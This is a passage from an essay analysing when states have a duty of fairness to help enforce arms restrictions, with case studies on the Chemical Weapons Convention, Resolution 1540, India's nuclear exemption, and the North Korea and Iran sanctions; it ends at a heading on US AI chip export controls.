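Cullity thinks people can free ride unfairly even on benefits they never sought. In one of his examples, the fishermen on a polluted lake agree to stop polluting it and to help pay for the clean-up. One refuses because he did not ask for the benefit. Anyone who excuses him but condemns the passenger who rides a bus without paying must explain why deliberately taking a benefit is worse than refusing to pay for one that arrives anyway. Cullity argues that the difference can't be that the passenger plans her day around the buses, because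 those who pay do so too. Nor can it be that she intended to ride free, because she may have expected a conductor who never came. He concludes that the unfairness in both cases consists in refusing to pay for a benefit that exists only because others pay.

He still needs to exclude cases like that of elves who repair your shoes overnight and leave you a bill. He therefore holds that refusing to contribute is unfair only under three conditions:

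- The scheme leaves the person better off overall, even after they pay their share.
- Practically everyone would not be worse off if people had to meet all similar demands as well.
- The person is not raising a legitimate moral objection to the scheme by refusing.

The elves' case fails the second condition, because commerce would break down if anyone could do unrequested work and charge for it. The fishermen's case meets it, and a widely accepted ban on chemical weapons probably does too, since most states would be safer if all of them helped enforce such bans. A unilateral export control meets the condition much less well. If one country's rules bound every state that gained from them, its rival's rules would too, and a port could receive conflicting demands about the same cargo.

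Applying Cullity's first condition also requires deciding which gains and losses count. If a fisherman finds treasure inside a fish, he does not owe more for the clean-up, because the others were not trying to provide treasure. Likewise, the Swedish arms industry gained technical knowledge when German companies moved work abroad, but the Treaty of Versailles was not intended to produce that gain, so it adds nothing to what Sweden might have owed for the safety the treaty brought. Trade lost through an embargo does count, because the states that organise an embargo are responsible for the losses it causes.

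He leaves out benefits that depend on some people refusing to take part. Suppose a total embargo would drive its target to war, and this is prevented only because a few countries still sell the target food. A government that refuses to join the embargo could fairly reply that it owes the peace to those countries rather than to the embargo.

The third condition requires a state to express its objection through the refusal itself. A government would not meet this condition if it let its companies arm Germany for profit and called the Treaty of Versailles unjust only when others complained.

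### What changes when the beneficiary is a state

Acceptance is easier to establish for governments than for citizens, because governments study their neighbours' weapons, negotiate for advantages and record their decisions. Lefkowitz (2011) argues in *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law* that states can accept the benefits of international law, and that they have a fair-play duty to obey it only if they do. The United States, unlike the doctor's victim, asked for the advantages of German disarmament in a treaty. Israel did not ask for the Chemical Weapons Convention to protect it, but it knew where part of its new safety came from, so it probably meets Simmons's test for accepting an unavoidable benefit. The Netherlands in the 1920s is a harder case, since it was simply next to a country that others had disarmed.

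Klosko's argument from necessity is harder to apply to states than to individuals. Every state needs security, but another country's disarmament is only one source of it, alongside the state's own army, its allies and its geography. German disarmament was close to indispensable for Belgium, which Germany had invaded in 1914, but not for Bolivia. One can therefore presume acceptance only for states that a restriction protects from a serious threat.

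A state also has to pass the cost of enforcement on to its people. Miller (2009), in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, argues that the costs of limiting global warming should fall first on states, because they can coordinate individual behaviour on the necessary scale. The same reasoning applies to arms restrictions, but each government must then divide the cost fairly among its own people. An export ban may harm one port or industry whose workers gain no more from it than anyone else in the country. If the whole country owes the help, its taxpayers should compensate those workers.

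Klosko's newest work addresses whether beneficiaries may choose how they contribute. In one example, Clara's neighbours trim the local trees and tell her to paint the firehouse red in return. Even if she gains more from the trimmed trees than she would lose by painting, the demand is unfair, because the neighbours chose both their task and hers without consulting her. But Klosko gives recipients of indispensable goods less freedom. A conscript who would rather make documentaries about the army cannot substitute them for military service, because the country might have no defence if everyone had the same choice, and because people tend to overestimate their own contributions. Klosko thinks citizens should settle such disagreements democratically and follow the result.

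States have no comparable procedure for arms restrictions. The most powerful enforcers usually write the rules, so other beneficiaries are often in Clara's position. This gives them some freedom to choose how they contribute, for example by sending inspectors or money instead of imposing sanctions. Norman Davis made such a choice in 1933 when he offered to take part in supervision but not in "pressure". If every power had chosen the same contribution, nobody in Europe would have acted on the inspectors' reports.

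### From keeping a rule to enforcing it

The fair play principle is mainly about doing what the other participants do. On Hart's view, a country that benefits when others stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere should stop its own tests, but that argument doesn't oblige it to help catch a country that continues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes schemes that require people to contribute resources from schemes that require them to restrain themselves. Keeping to an arms limit is mostly a matter of restraint. Enforcing one means spending money, using intelligence resources, giving up trade and sometimes losing lives. Anyone who argues from fairness that a state must help with enforcement therefore has to show that enforcement is part of its share.

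Some arms treaties make enforcement part of each party's fair share. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires all parties, even those that own no chemical weapons, to pass criminal laws against violations. If a state outside the convention owes the parties similar conduct in return for the safety they provide, it should presumably pass such laws too.

Another reason is that a state controls its own territory, and other countries have no authority to police the companies there. If a government promises restraint but lets those companies sell what it will not, its promise achieves little. The argument from fairness is therefore strongest for the first two levels of help, which are not assisting evasion and controlling one's own firms.

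When arms restrictions are imposed rather than agreed, enforcement is often the only cooperative work. After the First World War, France, Britain and the other victors forced Germany to disarm, and they cooperated by inspecting it, threatening it and occupying part of its territory. A state that benefited could contribute fairly only by taking on some of the enforcement or paying for it.

Political scientists use the term "second-order free riding" for following a rule, or benefiting from it, while leaving others to enforce it. Whether this is unfair depends on what the enforcers are doing. Britain stayed out of the occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, but it was not free riding on German disarmament, because the occupation was mainly about reparations.

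States may also disagree about whether any work remains. Klosko points out that defence has to continue year after year, whereas trees that need trimming once a decade require no work in between. Arms restrictions involve both kinds of task, because a stock of rifles has to be destroyed only once, but someone has to keep watching for new ones. In the mid-1920s, Britain and France disagreed about how much work was left. They could both have accepted the fair play principle and still differed over what Britain owed.

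Even if a state owes a share of enforcement, other states may have no right to force it to contribute. Nozick insists that an argument for an enforceable obligation must show both that the obligation exists and that others may enforce it. For example, if someone promises never to force you to do something, and you then promise them that you will do it, you are obliged to do it but they may not force you.

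Cullity reaches a similar conclusion about the lake. If the fishermen could use force to settle their complaint, everyone with a complaint about fairness could do the same, and practically everyone would be worse off than if they left force to the police. He allows coercion only where the scheme provides for it and the whole scheme, including the coercion, meets his three conditions. States have no world police, but the danger he describes is greater among them because each would judge its own case. A government that thinks a neighbour is free riding can protest or withdraw favours, but it needs some further justification to punish the neighbour for failing to join an embargo.

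### When other states do less than their share

Suppose six states should each supply ten inspectors, and two supply none. The other four can send ten each, which leaves the inspectorate a third short, or send fifteen each and fill the gap. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack*, discusses cases like this, including international agreements on fishing quotas and greenhouse gas emissions. He holds that the states that have complied need not, as a matter of justice, do more, and that the two that sent no one remain responsible for the missing twenty inspectors. The philosopher Liam Murphy reaches a similar result, since he thinks it would be unfair to ask those who have done their share to make up for those who have not.

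Anja Karnein accepts that the extra burden is unfair and that responsibility stays with the defaulters, but she denies that this settles whether others must take it on. What people owe to someone in danger is separate from what they owe to one another as fellow rescuers. If two bystanders should each pull one drowning child from a pond and one of them walks away, the other may have a grievance against him, but the second child can still complain if the other bystander leaves too. Zofia Stemplowska also defends a duty to do more when it is necessary to help people in dire need.

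Karnein and Stemplowska have the better argument about emergencies, but it supports only a limited duty to enforce arms restrictions. It is most persuasive when an attack is close and a state could help prevent it without an unreasonable burden. Many violations, such as hiding old rifles or exceeding a limit on troops, pose a danger that is remote or hard to measure. The case for making compliant states do more is weaker then, because nobody is yet in dire need. The duty also exists to protect the people at risk, so it would not give France a right to extra British help merely because the United States had stayed away.

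Miller's examples rely on an agreed division of the work, which arms enforcement often lacks. If states have not settled how many inspectors each should send, they cannot easily tell who has defaulted. Each can claim that it has done its part and that others are responsible for the shortfall. The victors who signed the Treaty of Versailles were in this position.

### Who has a claim on the beneficiary

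The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fair-play duty as owed to those who cooperate in a scheme, because their cooperation makes its benefits possible. When states agree to mutual restrictions, the duty is therefore owed to the states that accept the limits. New START limited the arsenals of two of China's rivals, the United States and Russia, but not China's own. If this put China under any obligation to them, the natural way to meet that obligation was to restrain its own arsenal. China could reply that its arsenal was much smaller and that equal limits would not have required an equal sacrifice.

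When victors impose a restriction, the restricted state makes most of the sacrifice, so the enforcers cannot claim repayment for it. Nozick writes that people "need not repay you for costless-to-provide benefits which yet others provided them". The enforcers can ask other beneficiaries to share only the cost of enforcement, minus whatever the restricted state has paid.

Germany itself paid much of the cost of enforcement. It had to pay for the inspectors and, under Article 249 of the Treaty of Versailles, for the occupying armies. France could not fairly have asked the Netherlands to share costs that Germany had covered. But France could point to burdens that German payments did not cover, above all the risk of having to confront Germany again, perhaps alone.

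Britain owed France the most help with that risk. It had helped write the terms and choose the inspection methods, and it had gained from the end of the German fleet. The United States had also accepted the benefits, but it had less to fear from a German army across the Atlantic, so it owed a smaller share of the help. At a minimum, fairness required it not to weaken the limits whose advantages it claimed. The sale of aircraft engines to Germany in 1933 and 1934 was therefore harder to defend than the failure to protest in 1935. Belgium, which had helped occupy the Rhineland, could have complained about both. Romania had a weaker claim, because it had mostly been a beneficiary itself.

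The neutrals owed less than Britain or the United States because they had neither written the terms nor asked for the benefits. On Cullity's view, the Netherlands and Sweden might still have had a duty to exercise some control over German arms work on their territory, if the limits on Germany were fair. France would have struggled to show that they owed more.

Germany may have had a stronger claim than any of the enforcers. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick sets out a principle for compensating people who are forbidden to do something risky. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. Driving is a normal and important part of life, so those who stop him for their own safety must compensate him for the disadvantage. They owe him enough to make up for how much worse placed the ban leaves him than other people, but not enough to make him as well off as he was before.

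Large European states in the 1920s normally kept air forces and conscripted soldiers, but the victors, for their own safety, banned Germany from doing either. The ban left Germany less able to defend itself than its neighbours, as the occupation of the Ruhr showed. Under Nozick's principle, the victors could have compensated Germany by guaranteeing its borders, or removed the disadvantage by reducing their own forces, as Germany demanded in its claim to equality. The Locarno guarantee partly did the first, since it also protected Germany's western border.

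The analogy is imperfect because the epileptic has hurt nobody, whereas Germany had invaded Belgium and France. If the arms limits were a just penalty for that war, or a reasonable precaution against a state that had just waged one, the victors might have owed no compensation. Germany was also evading the limits from the start, so it could not claim compensation for sacrifices it had not made. The principle also places the duty to compensate on those who impose the ban. Switzerland gained from German disarmament but had forbidden Germany nothing, so it owed Germany no compensation on this ground.

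Germany's possible claim affects what the enforcers may ask of the other beneficiaries. If France and Britain owed Germany a guarantee or some disarmament of their own and failed to provide it, a neutral could object that the scheme was unfair. Simmons denies that such an objection always cancels participants' duties. He thinks even members of a criminal conspiracy can owe one another a share of the work, although the injustice of a scheme may outweigh that duty. But his point is hard to extend to enforcement, because helping to enforce an unjust arms limit adds to the pressure on its victim, and a state cannot owe its partners help in wronging someone else.

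### Benefits that come from a wrong

Some philosophers think that people who gain from an injustice have duties to its victims even if they did nothing to cause it. Daniel Butt defended this view in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), arguing that someone who sincerely condemns an injustice cannot consistently keep what they gained from it while its victims go uncompensated. If the wrongdoer will not compensate the victims, the innocent beneficiary may have to.

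Christian Barry and David Wiens accept some duties of this kind but think Butt's view covers too much. In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), they argue that innocent beneficiaries have a special duty to the victims only if receiving or keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle should return it, because keeping it continues to deprive the owner. A baker who gains customers after an arsonist burns down a rival bakery does not prolong the rival's loss by keeping the extra income, and so has no special duty to the rival, though the baker might still help out of kindness.

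Neither version gives much support to a duty to enforce arms restrictions. A state made safer by another's disarmament has usually benefited from a lawful limit rather than a wrong. If the limit is unjust, it wrongs the restricted state, so the beneficiary would owe that state compensation or help in removing the limit, and helping to enforce it would make the wrong worse.

The argument fits those who profit from violations much better. If secret German rearmament wronged France and Belgium, then the shipyards' design office in The Hague and the American companies that licensed engines profited from that wrong. Continuing the business also helped sustain the danger, which meets Barry and Wiens's condition. The resulting duty is to stop the business and perhaps give up the profits, but not to join sanctions. It depends on having profited from the violation, regardless of how much the state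 gained from the original limit.

### Five conditions for a duty of fairness

Fairness can require a beneficiary state to help enforce an arms restriction when all of the following conditions hold.

1. **The restriction is worth its cost to that state.** Its added safety must exceed the cost of the help, including lost trade. Britain and France judged this differently in the 1920s, and no one had authority to decide between them. The benefit also has to be one that the restriction aims at, so accidental commercial gains do not count.

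2. **The terms are fair.** This includes the terms for the restricted state, because enforcement puts pressure on it. A state that refuses for this reason should say so openly and should not meanwhile profit from evasion.

3. **The state has accepted the benefit, or the benefit is indispensable to it.** A treaty right such as the American one is clear evidence of acceptance. A vague improvement in world security is not enough.

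4. **The participants themselves bear costs of enforcement.** They cannot ask others to repay what the restricted state has already paid, or to do work that they refuse to do themselves. After 1935 Britain was poorly placed to ask anyone to uphold the naval limits on Germany, since it had just agreed to replace them.

5. **The share is proportionate.** Simmons would have people carry burdens in proportion to their benefits. A port that gains little but could block a crucial shipment therefore owes little on grounds of fairness, even if its help is very valuable. If the main beneficiaries want it to do more, they should pay the difference.

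## How control regimes bring in states that would rather stay out

A state that owes help out of fairness can still refuse, and other states usually have no right to compel it. Governments that want a restriction kept have found two other ways to get help. They can put states that stay out at a disadvantage, usually by denying them something they want to buy, or they can go through the UN Security Council, which can impose the same duty on almost every state at once.

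### Why each state would rather leave enforcement to others

Suppose five states each gain 10 if a restriction on a sixth state holds. It holds if at least three of the five enforce it. Each enforcer gives up 4, so it nets 6, while a state that abstains nets 10. All five want the restriction to hold, but each hopes to be one of the two that abstain, a problem known as second-order free riding.

Each state's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If exactly two others will enforce, its own help decides whether the restriction holds, so it nets 6 by enforcing and nothing by abstaining. If three others will enforce, it does better to abstain. If fewer than two will, it would lose 4 by enforcing. The stable outcomes are therefore exactly three enforcers or none. The figures do not determine which three should enforce, so every government has a reason to wait and to play down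 how much it values the restriction. If too many wait, the restriction fails and all five get nothing.

Now suppose the enforcers shut abstainers out of a market or technology worth 5 to each abstainer. An abstainer then nets 5 and an enforcer still nets 6, so a state does better to join. If the lost access were worth only 3, an abstainer would net 7 and do better to stay out. In general, when a restriction would hold without a particular state's help, that state does better to join only if the access it would lose is worth more than what it would give up by helping. This applies whether the enforcers withhold chemicals, uranium or AI chips.

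The benefit of the restriction does not affect this condition, because the state receives it whether or not it joins. A state that gained only 1 from the restriction would still do better to join, losing 3 instead of 4, although it would prefer that the arrangement did not exist. Such a state would have no duty of fairness to help, since it would lose more by helping than it gained from the restriction. Denying access can thus bring in states that owe no help, so a state's decision to join is not evidence that it had a duty to.

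States that deny access to others also lose trade themselves. If each enforcer loses 1 in trade for every state it shuts out, two abstainers reduce its net gain from 6 to 4. An enforcer that quietly went on trading with them would keep 6. If the lost trade were worth 3 per abstainer, the enforcers would gain nothing from the restriction. A threat that succeeds causes very little loss, because no state ends up shut out. But abstainers will ignore the threat if they expect the enforcers to give in first, or if they can buy the same thing elsewhere. If another supplier charges them only 2 more, they lose 2 rather than 5 and are again better off abstaining.

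### Axelrod's metanorms

In principle, the enforcers could also penalise any member that kept trading with abstainers. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (1986) used a computer simulation to test the effects of such a rule, which he called a metanorm, meaning a willingness to punish those who fail to punish a violation.

Twenty simulated players had repeated chances to cheat. Each time a player cheated, it gained 3 points and every other player lost 1. A player who saw the cheating could punish the cheater, in which case the cheater lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. Players differed in boldness (the risk of discovery they would accept) and vengefulness (how likely they were to punish). Those that did well had more successors in the next generation, with occasional random changes to these traits.

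Axelrod first ran the simulation without a metanorm, five times for 100 generations each. Two runs ended with bold players and almost no punishment, and two with little boldness and little punishment. Only one ended with vengeful players who rarely cheated, which Mahmoud (2010) describes as the partial establishment of a norm. A player lost 2 points by punishing a cheater, but everyone shared the benefit, so players who left the punishing to others did better and multiplied. Punishment then became rare, and players gained by cheating.

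Axelrod then let players punish anyone who saw cheating and ignored it, with the same point losses as before. A player who ignored cheating still avoided losing 2 points, but now risked losing 9. In all five runs, players became vengeful and cheating became rare. This required enough vengeful players at the start, because otherwise nobody would punish those who ignored cheating.

States differ from Axelrod's players in ways that make it harder to maintain a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish cheats. In his model a single trait governs both kinds of punishment, so a player willing to punish cheats is equally willing to punish bystanders. But a government may gladly embargo a rival and still refuse to penalise an ally that keeps trading with that rival. His players also have equal power, whereas a large state can ignore penalties from small ones. And states often disagree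 about whether a violation happened, so those that did nothing may deny there was anything to punish.

### What outsiders lose under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention penalise non-members more gently, by limiting what they sell to them. The convention sorts the most sensitive chemicals into three schedules. Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention* sets out the trade rules for each schedule.

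| Schedule | Examples | Sales to states outside the convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Prohibited |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in dyeing textiles; DMMP, a flame retardant | Prohibited since 29 April 2000, apart from weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods |
| 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics; triethanolamine, used in cosmetics and cement | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the end use |

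For a Schedule 3 sale, the outside government must state the type and quantity of the chemical, its use, and the names and addresses of the users. It must also promise that no one will use the chemical for weapons or send it on to another country. By doing this, it helps a little at the second and third levels (policing its own territory and sharing information) without joining the convention.

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have a legal duty to refuse prohibited sales to outsiders, which reduces the temptation to keep trading with them. Parties also may not buy Schedule 2 chemicals from outsiders. These restrictions are consistent with the rule that treaties do not bind third states, because the duty falls on the parties and an outsider has no general right to their trade.

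The convention's export restrictions cost its parties little. Companies do not make Schedule 2 chemicals in large commercial quantities, so the parties lose few sales by refusing to export them to states outside the convention. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that companies produce in bulk, so the parties require only paperwork for those exports. Restrictions that cost little are easy to maintain, but they also limit what a state loses by staying out.

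In April 1997 the United States Senate was debating whether to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. Supporters said that staying out would cost the American chemical industry about $600 million a year out of $60 billion in exports (Congressional Record, 1997). An opponent said in a speech published on govinfo that joining would directly cost industry over $200 million a year. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued against ratification but accepted that American exporters would face stricter limits if the country stayed out.

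By these figures, joining made financial sense, but the figures measured different things. The $600 million was lost sales, not profit, and companies would have lost $200 million in profit only if they earned a third of those sales as profit. The chief executives of 53 large chemical companies nevertheless favoured the treaty, partly because they feared that customers would stop regarding American suppliers as reliable. The opponent complained that thousands of businesses, many of them small, would have to file costly reports. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

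Rautenbach and Kumar, writing for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, believe the trade rules have encouraged states to join. That is plausible for states with large chemical exports, though many of the parties trade few of these chemicals. The OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025) lists four states that have not joined: Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt has long tied its membership to Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons, and losing access to flame retardants is unlikely to outweigh that concern. North Korea does not formally respond to the OPCW's attempts to contact it.

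### A duty for every UN member

A Security Council decision can bind states that denial cannot influence because they want nothing the enforcers have. On 28 April 2004 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires all states to control goods and technology related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, regardless of which treaties they have joined.

Resolution 1540 followed the exposure of a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold uranium enrichment equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia had made parts for Libya's programme when the country had no general law controlling such exports. The resolution bars states from supporting private groups or individuals who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires states to pass and enforce laws to stop them. States must also account for sensitive materials,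 guard them, and control their export, transit and financing. Malaysia passed a comprehensive export control law in 2010.

The Security Council's power to impose the duties in Resolution 1540 comes from the UN Charter. Article 39 lets the Council determine that something threatens the peace, and Article 41 lets it then order measures that do not involve force. Members agree in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 48 covers the action they must take. If a decision conflicts with another treaty, Article 103 gives the Charter priority. The resolution's main paragraphs begin with "decides", the word the Council uses when it intends to bind members. A UN member outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, such as India, Israel or Pakistan, has therefore consented to these duties indirectly by joining the United Nations.

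Several governments objected that the Security Council was legislating when it adopted Resolution 1540. The Council had usually acted against a particular state or conflict, with measures that ended when the danger did. Resolution 1540 lays down general rules with no end date, as a treaty would, but without negotiations in which each state could refuse to be bound. India complained that the Council was taking on legislative functions. Pakistan said the Council could not legislate for the world, although it then voted for the resolution. The objection has some support in Article 26 of the Charter, under which the Council prepares plans for regulating armaments and submits them to the members, which suggests that members should be free to reject them.

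Defenders of Resolution 1540 can point out that Article 39 of the UN Charter refers to "any threat to the peace" without requiring the threat to come from one country, and that the measures listed in Article 41 are only examples. The Security Council had also issued a similar order in 2001, requiring all states to act against the financing of terrorism. Governments have mostly complied with Resolution 1540. Pakistan passed an export control law within months, and India passed one in 2005. In 2022 the Council extended the mandate of the committee that monitors the resolution's implementation until November 2032.

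Later practice has weakened the legal objection more than the political one. Each of the five permanent members can veto a rule it dislikes, so the Security Council can legislate against the will of any state except those five. This did limited harm in 2004 because the resolution calls for help mainly at the second level. It does not require any state to impose sanctions on another or give up weapons, and each state may decide which controls are "appropriate". A resolution ordering all members to police a limit on tanks or missiles between two permanent members would be much harder to defend.

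### India's exemption

Four years later, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, obtained much more detailed promises from India by offering it access to nuclear trade. The group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its members agree on export guidelines, which are political commitments that each government carries out through its own laws. Since 1992 they had generally refused nuclear supplies to any state without recognised nuclear weapons status unless it put all its nuclear facilities under international inspection. India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested again in 1998, would not accept inspection of all its facilities.

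On 6 September 2008 the 45 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus to an exemption that let them sell India fuel and reactors for civilian facilities under inspection. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities and to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency by 2014. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that lacked it, and to bring its export controls into line with the group's guidelines.

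Supporters of the exemption argued that denying India access for more than thirty years had not made it give up its weapons or join the treaty. By settling for less, the suppliers got inspectors into reactors that had been closed to them and got a potential exporter to follow their rules. India had a fairly good record of not spreading nuclear technology, and it made sense to preserve it. In terms of the worked example, the suppliers had asked India to give up more than the access was worth, and the exemption met the condition by asking for less.

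Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other members had wanted tougher terms, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. They gave way after the United States pressed them and India renewed its promises in a statement. The exemption allows members to consult if circumstances change but does not require them to stop selling. India described its moratorium as voluntary and kept what it regarded as its right to test.

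Critics also pointed out that India was short of uranium. If it could import fuel for its civilian reactors, it could use more of its own uranium for weapons. Eight power reactors would also stay outside inspection. Most of the commitments were already Indian policy, so India gave up little in return for the exemption. The exemption was also unfair to states that had given up nuclear weapons partly to get civilian nuclear trade. They could reasonably question what they had gained by accepting full inspection, since India had obtained much of the same trade with less.

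India's acceptance of inspections and export rules was a real gain, but critics were right about the effect on other outsiders. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China later supplied it with two more power reactors, saying that an agreement made before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 allowed the sale. Commercial interest also helps to explain why the restrictions on nuclear trade with India ended when they did. The United States, France and Russia all hoped to sell India reactors, so keeping it out was costing them business as well.

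### North Korea after the UN experts left

Security Council sanctions can require more help than Resolution 1540 does, including freezing assets and stopping trade. In its 2017 sanctions on North Korea, the Council also prohibited UN members from letting North Koreans earn income in their territory and gave governments until 2019 to send home those who already did. China and Russia voted for both resolutions that contain these rules.

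For 14 years a UN panel of experts reported on violations of the North Korea sanctions. Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force, so no state's duties changed, but the Security Council no longer received evidence from a panel that included Russian and Chinese nationals. In October 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. No resolution required them to do this, so their monitoring is voluntary help at the third level.

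The MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries. Their labour earned the North Korean government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The government confiscates 80 to 90 per cent of their wages and spends part of the money on its nuclear and missile programmes.

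Nearly all of these North Korean workers are in China and Russia, the two permanent Security Council members that border North Korea. China had between 20,000 and 70,000, and about 10,000 new workers arrived there between January 2025 and January 2026. Russia had between 15,000 and 30,000, some of them making military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, the Russian government issues student visas to disguise the workers. If so, Russian officials apparently still see some advantage in not breaking the ban openly.

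The ranges are wide because it is hard to count people whose hosts are hiding them. The MSMT relies on information from its members and public sources, and it says it cannot verify everything in the media reports it uses. Before publishing, it told 35 countries what it had found about them and offered to include any substantive replies. This makes the findings more credible, but the eleven members are the United States and its allies or close partners, so the countries they accuse can dismiss the report more easily than a UN document.

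North Korea did so in September 2026, when it called the report illegal and described its labour arrangements with other countries as "legitimate rights", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026). The eleven governments do not regard their team as an adequate replacement either. They asked the Council to restore the UN panel with its former strength and structure, in a statement reproduced in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026). They also urged all UN members to hold those who assist the violations accountable, including through domestic action.

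In late October the eleven governments and the European Union called for continued enforcement and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and workers abroad. North Korea replied that sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). The new sanctions go beyond monitoring to the fourth level of help, imposing penalties. But the states that do most of the enforcing have little trade with North Korea to withhold, and China and Russia can veto any Security Council attempt to penalise them for employing North Korean workers.

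### Whether the Iran sanctions exist

Russia's veto in 2024 ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea but left the sanctions in place. China and Russia deny that any UN sanctions on Iran remain in force.

The dispute comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement, in which Iran accepted limits and inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the agreement. Under the resolution's "snapback" mechanism, any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a single Western veto could block an extension of the relief and Russia could not block the return of sanctions.

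Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. The Security Council failed to extend the sanctions relief on 19 September. A second attempt a week later received four votes in favour and nine against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat treated the sanctions as back in force from 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and restrict its missile programme.

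China and Russia argue that the three European governments lost the right to trigger snapback by breaking the agreement themselves, and that the United States caused the crisis by leaving it in 2018. In their view, the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired as planned on 18 October 2025. Iran agrees, and in a letter of 2 December 2026 it rejected a new report by the Secretary-General, arguing that the resolution under which he wrote it had expired (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

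The European governments have the better reading of the text. Snapback depended on a participant's own belief that Iran was in serious breach, and no clause required that participant to have complied fully itself. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, most Council members rejected the attempt because the country had left the agreement, whereas Britain, France and Germany had stayed in. Still, the principle that a party should not profit from its own breach gives the Russian argument some weight, and no court has ruled on it.

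The disagreement has paralysed the committee that supervises the sanctions, because it works by consensus. *Iran* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes nine requests to the committee to release frozen assets. China and Russia replied to each that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions, but they did not block the requests. At least some governments must have thought the sanctions were in force, because otherwise the requests would have been unnecessary.

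The panel of experts that should have returned with the sanctions on Iran never started work. In April 2026, China and Russia rejected all eight candidates that the Secretariat proposed, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). In June, Liberia suggested that the Secretariat report temporarily in the panel's place, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. On 17 September, China and Russia vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted for the extension, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions remained "binding on each and every UN member state".

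The United States accuses Russia of breaking UN sanctions on Iran that Russia refuses to recognise. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that the US ambassador, Mike Waltz, said Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025. Another American statement, published by VOA, adds a delivery of attack helicopters in January 2026. If the sanctions are in force, these transfers broke a duty that Russia accepted when it joined the United Nations, but if the sanctions lapsed, Russia broke no UN embargo.

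Waltz announced on 1 October that the United States would set up its own monitoring panel on Iran and invite other countries to join, but he did not say how it would work. The plan resembles the MSMT, which monitors sanctions on North Korea. The new panel would have a harder task because it would report breaches of rules that the accused states say do not exist, whereas the MSMT can cite resolutions that China and Russia voted for. The United States is also less able to present itself as a neutral monitor because it and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026.

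In November the G7 promised to keep applying the sanctions and urged Iran to resume cooperating with the IAEA, according to *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. UN inspectors have been unable to check Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025. At the time of the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade (Siasat, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

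Governments outside the dispute still have to decide what to do with suspicious shipments. Suppose customs officers in an East African port find missile parts bound for Iran. According to the UN Secretariat and most Security Council members, the port's government must stop the cargo, even if it has no quarrel with Iran and gains little from the sanctions. China and Russia say it has no such duty, and either may be one of its important trading partners or arms suppliers. The committee that would normally advise the government has had no chair all year.

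## American AI chip controls and the countries the chips pass through

The United States restricted the sale of AI chips to China on its own. Governments dispute whether the UN sanctions on Iran still exist, but nobody claims that the Security Council or a treaty restricts these chip sales. The American restriction works only if companies in many other countries comply, and those countries' governments have to decide how much to do to ensure compliance.

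### What the United States restricts

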